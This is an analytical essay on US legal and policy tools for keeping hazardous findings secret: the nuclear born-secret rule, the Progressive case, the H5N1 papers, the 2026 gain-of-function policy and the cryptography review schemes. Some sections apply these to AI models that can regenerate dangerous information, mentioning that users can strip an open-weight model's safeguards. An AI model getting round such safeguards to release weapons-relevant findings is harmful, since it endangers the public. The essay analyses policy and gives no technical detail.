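The government's Livermore laboratory had been working on laser fusion in secret since 1960. In 1972, after Siegel complained to the press, the government let a Livermore physicist, John Nuckolls, describe the idea at a conference and in *Nature*. As a result, KMS lost much of its commercial advantage. Siegel died in 1975 after having a stroke while asking Congress for support. GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978) describes the company working under federal contracts. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary declassified most of the remaining secret research on this kind of fusion in the 1990s, according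 to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021).

Nobody could easily establish whether Brueckner had found the idea independently. He told Wellerstein that he had not known of Livermore's work, but accepted that his knowledge of the hydrogen bomb might have influenced him. Under the born-secret rule, the question did not matter legally, because the rule applies wherever an idea comes from. Not having to settle the question would be an advantage with AI systems, since it can be very hard to tell whether a model derived a result or pieced it together from its training data.

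The clearest example of the rule being applied to a private invention is SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing it since 1992, and the American company USEC bought rights to it in 1996. In June 2001, a notice in the Federal Register (2001) announced that the Secretary of Energy had classified "certain elements" of the process as Restricted Data. An official told Secrecy News that the decision was "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest it. They probably lost little, since a company would want to keep the details of a valuable industrial process from competitors anyway.

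The decision kept details of the process secret but did not stop its development. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed a plant in North Carolina that would use the process, although the Federation of American Scientists and other arms control advocates argued that it could help nuclear weapons spread.

Secrecy News first described SILEX as the only case of its kind, then published a correction. The head of the Energy Department's classification office recalled at least one other private enrichment technology, and a former head recalled that the government had treated some KMS technology as classified. The current head also pointed to a 1972 notice that directed "any person" working on isotope separation, the type of process used to enrich uranium, to inform the commission once a method worked.

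These companies had reasons to cooperate with the government. The centrifuge companies held government permits, KMS needed the commission's approval, and an enrichment plant needs a licence. A drug company like the one in Case A also depends on regulators, so it might comply too. The government has much less leverage over a magazine that wants nothing from it.

### The Progressive case

In late February 1979, the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, had assigned it. Morland had little training in physics and no security clearance. He worked from interviews with weapons scientists and published material, including an encyclopedia article by the bomb's co-inventor, Edward Teller. Morland and his editor wanted to show that nuclear secrecy was ineffective and kept citizens out of an important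 debate.

The magazine sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March. A judge temporarily banned publication the next day and later that month issued a preliminary injunction, which extended the ban pending trial.

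According to James Goodale's column in the New York Law Journal, the government argued that even Morland's original work could be Restricted Data, so it did not need to show that he had stolen anything. Its lawyers said the born-classified idea was "not so surprising when one considers the extraordinary context", because Congress had been making the production of fissionable material a government monopoly. They also argued that public facts could become secret when someone combined them in a new and dangerous way.

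*United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) gives the judge's reasons for the injunction. The magazine said its information was already public, but Warren concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in the public literature. He also thought it took skill to recognise the relevant public facts and ask the right questions. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many experts, but it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner. Only five countries had one 26 years after the first American test. He rejected the argument that others would get the bomb eventually, saying that time itself can matter.

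The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren considered that case different because the history concerned past events, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had forbidden publication. He also held that the Atomic Energy Act was neither too vague nor too broad as applied to the magazine.

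He argued mainly that a mistaken ban would seriously harm press freedom but a later court or legislature could correct it, while a mistaken refusal to ban the article "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He likened the article to the publication of troop movements in wartime, a recognised exception to the general rule against prior restraint. He also concluded that the danger would have justified an injunction even without a statute. In principle, a later judge could apply that reasoning to a paper on a dangerous virus, though no court is bound to follow a preliminary ruling by one district judge.

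The comparison of harms is persuasive only if the ban is likely to work. If others can find and publish the same information, a ban restricts free speech and prevents very little harm. Warren recognised that individuals with enough skill and patience could work out secret information from public sources. He treated this as evidence that such work was difficult, but several people had done it within months.

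*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, recounts what followed. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, explained the secret in a letter to another senator, which one newspaper published and others threatened to publish. Meanwhile, the magazine had asked Warren to lift the injunction. His opinion in response was classified, and the defendants could not read it.

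The government then dropped the case, and the magazine printed Morland's article in November. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that it dismissed the appeal on 1 October. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. The lawsuit also drew attention to the secret by confirming that a writer with little training in physics had got something important right.

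### A born-secret rule for biology or chemistry

The idea of extending such secrecy beyond nuclear physics is at least as old as the *Progressive* case. In a brief to Warren, the Federation of American Scientists warned that recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources, might one day reveal "means of destruction that ought not be published". The federation wanted the parties to settle such conflicts out of court and did not propose a new statute. Vanzant's board for biology papers would be closer to secrecy orders, because a finding would become secret only after the board acted.

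Supporters of a born-secret rule could argue that it is the only US approach that covers a private finding from the moment it is made, when secrecy is most valuable because only one person or company has the finding. The company in Case A could not lawfully sell or post its list, and the government would not need to own the list or prove where it came from. Warren's argument about the consequences of error may also apply more strongly to biology, because a small group might be able to use a dangerous virus, whereas a hydrogen bomb is useful only to a state with a large industry.

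A statute would first have to define the secret information. One option is to copy the nuclear definition and cover all data on the design, manufacture or use of biological and chemical weapons. This would probably include the list in Case A, especially if the search had selected compounds for their toxicity. It would probably miss Case B, where the researchers have predicted how a virus might evade immunity but have not designed a weapon. Congress could instead cover all data on changes that make a virus more dangerous. That would include the university's prediction, along with much of the work scientists do to design vaccines and track new strains.

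A restricted category is harder to define for biology, which has no equivalent of special nuclear material. Every nuclear weapon needs such material and few organisations can produce it, so a definition built around it affects relatively few people. By contrast, many ordinary laboratories work with viruses and toxic chemicals. The Energy Department also keeps its broad category manageable by presuming that basic science, including chemistry, biology and medicine, is unclassified. A biological rule that exempted basic biology would exempt most of what it was meant to control.

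A more promising model is an exception for new methods of isotope separation. Quist describes these as becoming secret only in "adolescence", because research can remain open until a method shows a reasonable potential to produce practical quantities of material for weapons. A biological rule could likewise apply only once there was good evidence that a finding worked, which would leave most early research unrestricted. But the rule would not cover the compounds in Case A or the viral change in Case B, because these are untested predictions and a responsible laboratory would not run the experiments needed to confirm them.

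Congress would also have to decide when the duties begin. If the compounds in Case A are secret from birth, the company holds secret data as soon as its software writes the list, even if nobody reads it. An employee who then sends the file to a contractor may commit no crime, having no reason to believe it is harmful, but the information has still spread. A reporting duty modelled on nuclear law would help if a chemist noticed the danger, but its 180-day deadline could leave the government uninformed for a long time. To cover unread results, the law would have to require companies to screen their output, and it would then regulate how they conduct research as well as what they keep secret.

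In Case B, a reporting duty would give officials a chance to see the prediction before publication. Unlike the current rule for grantees, the duty would not depend on the university believing that its result required classification, but someone would still have to recognise that the result fitted the definition. If officials then wanted to keep the prediction secret, they would be restricting a journal article, and the university could raise the constitutional question left open in 1979.

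The government would then have to decide who could see the data. Under the nuclear rules, people need a security clearance, and since 1955 companies have been able to apply for permits to use some Restricted Data in civilian work. A similar permit system might suit a company that wanted to use the list in Case A to make drugs safer. It would suit Case B less well, because some of the researchers who made the prediction might not qualify for a clearance, and the people who could use it best include vaccine designers and public health laboratories in other countries. As the botulinum toxin case showed, withholding data from such groups can delay the discovery that a defence already works.

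The rules for release would also need to differ from nuclear practice. The "undue risk" test could work for biology, because it lets officials weigh the value of a vaccine against the danger of misuse. But the ban on commenting on leaks could be harmful. If the user in Case C posted the viral change online, health officials might need to confirm it was real and tell laboratories what to look for. A biological statute would therefore need an exception for warnings, and probably a quick way to release the university's paper once the information was public elsewhere.

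### Models that can regenerate the secret

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton University apply the existing nuclear rule to AI. They argue that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them from public sources. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. But users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so if nuclear information is retrievable from its parameters, the parameters themselves might be secret from the moment training put it there.

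Zhang and Henderson think a developer would have a weak defence if it argued that it did not intend to help anyone build a bomb, since Warren appeared to treat the article's danger as enough to show that the magazine had reason to believe it would cause harm. They add that a developer's public warnings about nuclear risks could count against it. If courts accepted this, developers would have a reason to say less about dangers they had found.

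Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and to test both open-weight models and AI systems that can do research on their own. Such tests are feasible for nuclear weapons because the government already knows most of the secrets and can check whether a model produces them. Testing is harder in biology because officials could test a model for known hazardous findings, but not for findings nobody has made yet, which are the ones a born-secret rule is meant to catch. If a model counted as secret whenever it could generate such a finding, no developer could be sure that releasing a model's parameters was lawful.

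Capable models also weaken the factual basis of Warren's decision. He thought Morland's article was dangerous partly because few people had the skill to find the right facts and combine them. If a public model has that skill, suppressing one article gives much less protection. Zhang and Henderson question whether information controls are the right tool once ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments might do better to intervene at later stages.

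In Case C, the user already has the model and the finding. Quist notes that the Atomic Energy Act implies that even nuclear information from other countries is Restricted Data, so Congress could write a similar rule for biological information that formally covered this user. US officials could then order American websites to remove the model, but they would not know who the user was and would have no practical way to delete the user's copy. The university in Case B would still be bound by the rule until an official released its paper.

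## Review of dangerous biology before publication

No US statute makes a biological finding secret from the moment of discovery. Officials who want to keep a finding out of print have to rely on the goodwill of scientists and editors or on the conditions attached to federal grants, and over two decades they have shifted towards grant conditions. In 2011 the decisive check came when a paper reached a journal, whereas under a policy that the White House approved in July 2026 it comes when a researcher applies for funding.

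An early check can stop a dangerous laboratory experiment before there is a result to publish, but it is less useful for automated research, because an AI system can finish a prediction before anyone has proposed an experiment.

### Directive 189 and the first reviewers

National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, limits how funding agencies can control publication. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, but not proprietary research or industrial development. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the agency must classify the work, and it should consider whether classification will be necessary before making the award. Otherwise, the agency may not restrict how scientists conduct or report the research unless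 a statute allows it.

An agency worried about a paper can either classify it or leave it unrestricted. Classification works poorly for virology because few of the people who make vaccines or track outbreaks have security clearances.

Two years after the anthrax letters of 2001, a group of journal editors agreed that they would sometimes have to change or refuse a paper because its potential harm outweighed its benefits. In 2004, a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, known as the Fink report. It listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to transmit. The committee wanted universities' existing biosafety committees to review such experiments first, and it left decisions about publication to scientists and journals.

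On the committee's advice, the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could recommend that authors withhold information but could not order them to. This resembled the voluntary review that cryptographers had tried in the 1980s.

Editors who have described how they screen papers say they flag a tiny share and refuse almost none. Hazardous papers may be rare, their authors may withhold them, or ordinary peer reviewers may fail to recognise them. A low number of refusals is consistent with any of these explanations.

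### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people and hardly ever spreads between them, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That year, two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported modified versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin.

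Slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, trace the dispute to a talk in Malta where Fouchier announced the result. By the time the NSABB saw the manuscripts, everyone who followed the field knew such a virus was possible. In Bostrom's terms, the idea was already public, so reviewers could protect only the data.

CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* recounts that in December 2011 the board recommended publishing the two papers without key details, out of concern that someone could use those details to make and release a highly dangerous virus. Redaction could work only if scientists with a good reason to see the missing details could still get them. The editor of *Science*, which had Fouchier's paper, would cooperate only if the government had a plan for giving those scientists access.

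Nobody produced a workable plan for sharing the details selectively. Public health laboratories in countries where H5N1 was circulating had among the strongest claims to them, but someone would have had to decide which laboratories and which staff qualified. Any useful list would have included so many people that the details were likely to leak. US export rules were another obstacle, because they exempt openly published research but not research shared privately with selected foreigners. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva preferred to delay both papers and then publish them in full.

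The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 in favour of communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision.

According to MDedge, a medical news service, the board still saw potential for misuse but no longer thought the papers contained information that would "immediately enable misuse". Fouchier had explained in February that the virus was less transmissible and less harmful than press reports had suggested. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* adds that the revised paper made clear the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets.

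These clarifications may well have persuaded the board. But its members also knew by then that the option they had chosen in December was unworkable, so voting against publication would have meant suppressing the work altogether. The six dissenters had read the same revised paper as the twelve members who voted for publication, which suggests how much such decisions depend on judgment even when experts have months to make them. The NIH director accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

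### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had learned of the project from the American debate, and according to the UNODA slides, officials saw an export licence as their only tool. European rules on dual-use goods also cover technical information, so officials reasoned that sending the manuscript to an American journal was an export. This was the first time any European government had required scientists to get a permit before submitting a paper to an international journal.

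Fouchier at first refused to apply for the export licence, then applied under protest and received it in April 2012. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that he could otherwise have faced up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines. The requirement covered applied research but not fundamental research, so the legal argument was about which kind this was. Research on how a virus might start a pandemic can plausibly count as either.

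Erasmus challenged the permit requirement and lost in September 2013. The ruling meant that similar Dutch papers would also need a permit in the future, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In the summer of 2015, an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling because the lower court should never have heard the case. Fouchier had already applied for and received the permit, so there was nothing to decide.

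The constitutional challenges to secrecy orders and to the born-secret rule ended in much the same way, before a higher court could answer the main question. Neither a Dutch virologist with a similar paper nor the government would have a binding judgment to rely on today. The licence did little to contain the finding, since officials granted it within weeks and the paper appeared in full. American officials would find it harder to require an export licence, because US export rules generally exclude research that a scientist submits to a journal for open publication.

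### Why the botulinum redaction went ahead

The 2013 report of a new botulinum toxin omitted the toxin's genetic sequence, which shows that redaction is at least feasible. Removing the sequence did not change the conclusions. A single public laboratory in California held the organism, and one journal had the paper. No foreign government was involved, and nobody had to negotiate with a second team.

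But the authors and the journal had no better way to share the sequence than the H5N1 reviewers had had. The lack of a channel led to full publication in the H5N1 case and, for botulinum, to the delay in testing existing antitoxins described earlier. A board's policy is incomplete if it recommends redaction without arranging access for defenders. Organised access of this kind, now called vetted access, came later and mostly from elsewhere.

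### From the journal to the grant application

The first government-wide policy on dual-use research of concern appeared on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second H5N1 meeting, according to the National Academies' *Official Statements* (2013). Under the policy, funding agencies had to look for seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. If an agency could not reduce a project's risk enough, it could classify the research, stop funding it or ask the researchers to redact their papers voluntarily. The board welcomed the policy but stressed that better processes for communicating such research were still urgently needed, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB Policy Update* (2012).

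The later policies dealt mainly with stages of research before publication. A 2014 policy moved much of the review work to universities, which NIH required to have a standing review committee by September 2015. Guidance in 2017 added a pre-funding review of projects likely to create more dangerous pandemic pathogens. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, trace this sequence from the Fink report onwards and note that such policies applied only to federally funded research.

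In 2024, the Biden administration merged these rules and extended them to more experiments, although *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2024) describes the new policy as narrower than one proposed the year before. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance. He was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

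The people who had to apply the policy found it less clear. Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists, who complained of undefined terms, missing guidance from agencies and unfunded paperwork. One participant said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants also feared that risky work would move to places with weaker rules. They were invited, so their views may not be typical, but their job was to make the policy work and most supported its aims.

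It never took effect. President Trump rescinded it by executive order on 5 May 2025, a day before it was due to start.

### The 2026 policy

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released eight days later. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means work that gives a biological agent new or stronger properties in ways that make it more dangerous. The earlier policies mostly subjected risky projects to review. This one refuses to fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

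1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from reversed versions of life's molecules
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response or a vaccine's effectiveness
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
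6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent

The ban applies only if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Since there is no list of pathogens, this second condition has to separate a pandemic threat from a routine experiment on a harmless microbe. Officials counted information hazards as one of these consequences, so a project could lose its funding partly because knowledge of its results would be dangerous, even if no organism escaped.

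The policy's second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers projects that might produce one of the outcomes. Federal agencies may fund these projects after review. The lead researcher first states in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, the researcher and a university committee of at least five experts analyse its risks and benefits. If an agency is interested in funding the project, the researcher and committee then prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming the banned kind. A single government-wide review body, with members from fields including microbiology, medicine, law enforcement and national security, makes a recommendation, ideally within 90 days. It can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers declared outside the rules.

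Researchers must keep checking whether a project falls into the banned category after the work starts. If it may, they must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years, and their employers may also be held responsible. New grants must state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, so a false declaration could lead to a fraud case as well as a lost grant.

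The rules were not fully in operation by late November 2026. The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance, but its opening section allows 180 days for what seems to be the same guidance. About a week after the earlier deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed the policy among future changes and advised institutions to watch for agency guidance. Projects that NIH flagged in 2025 stay paused until the guidance and the review body are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

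### What it leaves to others

The policy largely exempts the kind of research that AI systems do on their own. It lets researchers do purely computational work, such as designing new biological agents with software, as long as no "entity of concern" (a listed foreign country, institution or person) takes part. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent resulting from such work.

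This exemption treats the physical organism as the danger, although the definition of harm recognises that information can be dangerous too. There is still a reasonable case for the exemption, because a computer file can't escape from a laboratory and a ban on computational design would restrict vaccine research and much ordinary biology.

The White House will convene an interagency group to follow developments that involve both biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the group as a new oversight body that will review how the technology is used. The policy itself only asks the group to monitor, and gives it no power to stop or delay anything.

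The policy's provisions on publication are mostly suggestions. Journals "should consider" procedures for reviewing potential gain-of-function papers, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and any limits on information that were a condition of their funding. A project's risk plan can include telling publishers about a manuscript before submission. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness office, stresses that the policy is not meant to impede publication of basic or applied research.

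One sentence goes further: research institutions "will avoid public release of information compromising national security" or the safety and security of research. Officials did not define such information or assign anyone to identify it. If an agency used the sentence to hold back an unclassified university paper, the university could object that Directive 189 permits this only through classification or a statute. The funding conditions raise a similar problem, because an agency that makes secrecy part of a risk plan is restricting how scientists report fundamental research. The agency could answer that the scientists accepted the terms along with the money.

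The policy mostly doesn't cover private research, and according to its first footnote, only a new statute could stop all dangerous gain-of-function work in the United States. An interagency working group will study the options. In the meantime, an institution that takes federal life-science money must check all its life-science research, whoever pays for it, and report any privately funded work in either category once a year. Institutions without such funding are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. Those that don't may find it harder to get federal grants or contracts later, but that would deter only institutions that want them.

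### Supporters, critics and the paused projects

Supporters value the firmness of the ban. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presented it as the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives. The ASPR summary describes a "single, clear standard" replacing several complex and subjective policies. This claim has some merit, since a researcher following the 2012, 2014 and 2017 documents together had to work with three sets of definitions.

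Lipsitch, who liked the 2024 policy, doubts that the new standard is clear. He thinks its possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to an extract in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). His criticism deserves particular weight because he favours tighter control. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks officials intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. The American Society for Microbiology warns that shutting down such broad categories of work will weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should instead invest in safer facilities and training.

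Opinions are also split in hospitals. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes one consultant who supports the emphasis on reducing risk and another who asks what gap the new review body fills and who will choose its members.

The projects suspended in 2025 suggest how a broad definition works in practice. That June, NIH told grantees that it would end or suspend dangerous gain-of-function work. University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025) quotes NIH as defining such work by an increase in an agent's ability to cause disease or to spread. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, counts 40 suspended projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some were antibody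 studies with no direct connection to making a pathogen more dangerous.

The list of projects supports the narrower complaint that broad wording catches work that bears little resemblance to a pandemic threat, but it can't establish Gronvall's claim about officials' motives. The 2026 policy could release many of these projects, because a slow and treatable disease such as tuberculosis may not meet the condition about societal consequences. It could also keep them paused, because drug resistance, a routine subject of tuberculosis research, is one of the seven barred outcomes. Whether they are released will depend on guidance that agencies had not yet published in late November.

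### Chemistry

Chemistry has no equivalent of the NSABB, and no US policy requires anyone to check a chemistry paper for misuse before it appears. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires governments to declare certain chemicals and facilities and open them to inspection, but its inspectors do not review manuscripts. The Hague Ethical Guidelines, which chemists from many countries drew up in 2015, encourage chemists to guard against misuse but are not binding.

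The biology policies cover little of chemistry. The 2026 definition of a biological agent includes "biologically derived toxins", so it covers botulinum toxin but not a synthetic nerve agent. When Urbina and colleagues wrote up their search for toxic compounds in 2022, they had to decide for themselves what to withhold.

Some of this difference is justified. Unlike a chemical, a virus can multiply after an accident, so biologists have more reason to stop dangerous experiments early. Chemists also routinely measure toxicity in drugs, pesticides and solvents, so a rule that flagged every paper on toxic compounds would flag much of toxicology. These are better reasons for having no funding ban than for having no review at publication, where the concern is deliberate misuse and a recipe for a poison can be as useful to an attacker as one for a germ.

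### Case A: the company outside the rules

The company in Case A falls outside the 2026 policy for two separate reasons. It has no federal life-science funding, and its synthetic compounds are not biological agents. If the company took a federal grant for unrelated vaccine work, it would have to check all its life-science research against the seven outcomes. It could still leave the list of compounds out of its annual report, because each outcome concerns a biological agent.

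A journal could still ask questions if the company submitted a paper about the list. Journal review is the only point in the system where an outsider might see the finding, and the company can avoid it by not publishing or by posting the list on its own website.

### Case B: a prediction nobody has tested

The university's prediction in Case B matches the second barred outcome almost exactly, because a change that helps a virus evade immunity disrupts a beneficial immune response. But the ban does not apply because the work is purely computational. If the same researchers asked for federal money to make the altered virus and test the prediction, their proposal would at least need review and might be ineligible.

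Researchers may be able to publish a prediction about an altered virus more easily than they can test it. Restricting the tests is a sensible way to prevent accidents, since the virus would not exist. But it controls disclosure poorly, because the prediction reaches everyone while few responsible American laboratories can find out whether it is true. Editors would have to weigh the danger without knowing whether it is real.

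A cautious university might report the prediction anyway. Officials exempted computational work from the prohibition but did not say that it can never raise a concern, and the sentence about national security gives the university's lawyers a reason to worry. The lawyers have no office to ask for a binding answer. The funding agency could try to have the work classified or ask the researchers to hold the paper back. The researchers could refuse unless the work were classified or a statute barred publication.

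The decision whether to publish would probably fall to a journal. Its editors could apply the test that the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity used in 2012 and ask whether the paper would immediately enable misuse. A paper that would have passed in 2012 could fail now, because a capable AI model may help readers fill gaps that would have stopped most of them then. A harmless-looking summary could fail for the same reason, which makes redaction less reliable. Researchers can also post a preprint without waiting for the editors, and preprint servers screen papers only briefly.

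### Case C: the user who needs no grant

The user in Case C has no American grant to lose. Even if they had one, the computational exemption would protect the work unless they were an entity of concern. Journal review reaches slightly further than the funding rules because editors can question any author, regardless of nationality or funding. Fouchier worked in Rotterdam, but American reviewers examined his paper because he had NIH funding and wanted to publish in *Science*. An honest researcher abroad who got the result from an open-weight model might submit it to the same journals as the university and face the same questions.

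A user who meant harm would never submit a dangerous discovery for review. Foreign export controls would not help either. The Dutch government could demand an export licence from Fouchier only because it knew about his manuscript and where to find him.

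## Negotiated secrecy in cryptography, from the 1970s to 2026

US officials have often kept a private finding quiet just by asking, as they did with Hans Bethe's hydrogen bomb article in 1950. In negotiated secrecy, discoverers and the state agree on restraint without a binding order. The discoverers might show officials a paper before publication, leave out a method or stop a line of research, but they are legally free to refuse.

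Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, is the best-documented precedent for controlling the disclosure of hazardous AI findings. Since the 1970s, officials have tried secrecy orders, export controls and voluntary agreements on cryptographers, so the results of each can be compared. In 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in encryption now in use, told the government and kept the details to themselves.

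The agency in these negotiations has usually been the National Security Agency (NSA), which reads foreign governments' communications and protects American ones. In the 1970s, it worried mostly about new ways of making codes, because foreign governments might adopt ciphers it could not break. The 2026 findings, which help people break codes, fit the definition of a hazardous finding better than new ciphers do, because criminals and hostile states could use them against banks or power grids.

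### The secrecy orders of 1978

In 1977, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) scheduled a symposium that included several important papers on cryptography. Mitchel Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that a member, Joseph Meyer, wrote to warn that the speakers might face prosecution under arms export law. Meyer gave only a home address, but he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). The IEEE held the symposium anyway, and the government took no action. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that universities would provide legal backing. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

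That October, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied through a foundation for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor there, had invented. Six months later the patent office sent Davida a secrecy order. It gave no reason, no end date and no indication of how to appeal.

A second secrecy order covered the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for phone calls and CB radio that cost about $100. According to Time, the NSA first offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, and turned to the order only after they refused both.

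The NSA's own staff disagreed about whether the scrambler should be secret. Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an internal history saying that neither the research directorate nor the one that protects American communications thought it should be. One senior official pointed out that it relied on well-known techniques. Inman decided to "err on the side of national security", according to a passage in *newly unclassified nsa document on cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog.

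The inventors protested, and the press reported both cases widely. The patent office withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the scrambler's in October.

The academic and the group of entrepreneurs were unusual targets because they did not expect secrecy, while most people who received secrecy orders did. A patent official told the House Committee on Government Operations that the office issued 243 secrecy orders in fiscal 1979, and that 200 of the applications already carried classification markings when they arrived. At most 43 orders, out of more than 107,000 applications, therefore covered inventions that nobody had yet marked as secret. The academic and the entrepreneurs could also embarrass the government without revealing anything about their inventions.

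### The Justice Department's memo

Secrecy orders could not stop a cryptographer who published without seeking a patent. The government's other tool was the law Meyer had cited, which classed military uses of cryptography as munitions and required a licence to export them. On a broad reading, a talk to an audience that included foreigners was an export.

In a May 1978 memo, Justice Department lawyers told President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, that applying the licensing rules to ideas that private scientists and mathematicians had developed was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The House Committee on Government Operations printed the memo in the record of its 1980 hearings.

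The memo did not bind any court, and the rules were not repealed. But it showed that the government's own lawyers expected a compulsory scheme for academic papers to be vulnerable in court, which gave officials a good reason to look for a voluntary one.

### Voluntary review

The NSA first tried to gain influence through research grants. In 1977, an official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much basic research, agreed to send the NSA cryptography proposals for comment. The NSF required reasons for any objection and kept the right to fund the work anyway.

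In 1980, Inman objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the best-known academic cryptographers, saying that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. He suggested that they ask the NSA for money instead, but the NSF funded both. Adleman's grant required him to show the foundation potentially classifiable results before publication and to wait up to 60 days for a decision. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that wording and negotiated its own, pointing out that it already voluntarily sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts.

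The American Council on Education set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it. Its members had no security clearances, so they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed, and they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

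Under a scheme recommended in 1981, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return papers promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member panel, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals would not have to take part or accept the result.

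By 1982, the agency had reviewed about 46 papers, according to Wallerstein. It saw national security implications in two and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year at the time, so participation was substantial. The low number of disputes is weaker evidence that the arrangement worked, because researchers who expected a dispute could choose not to submit their papers.

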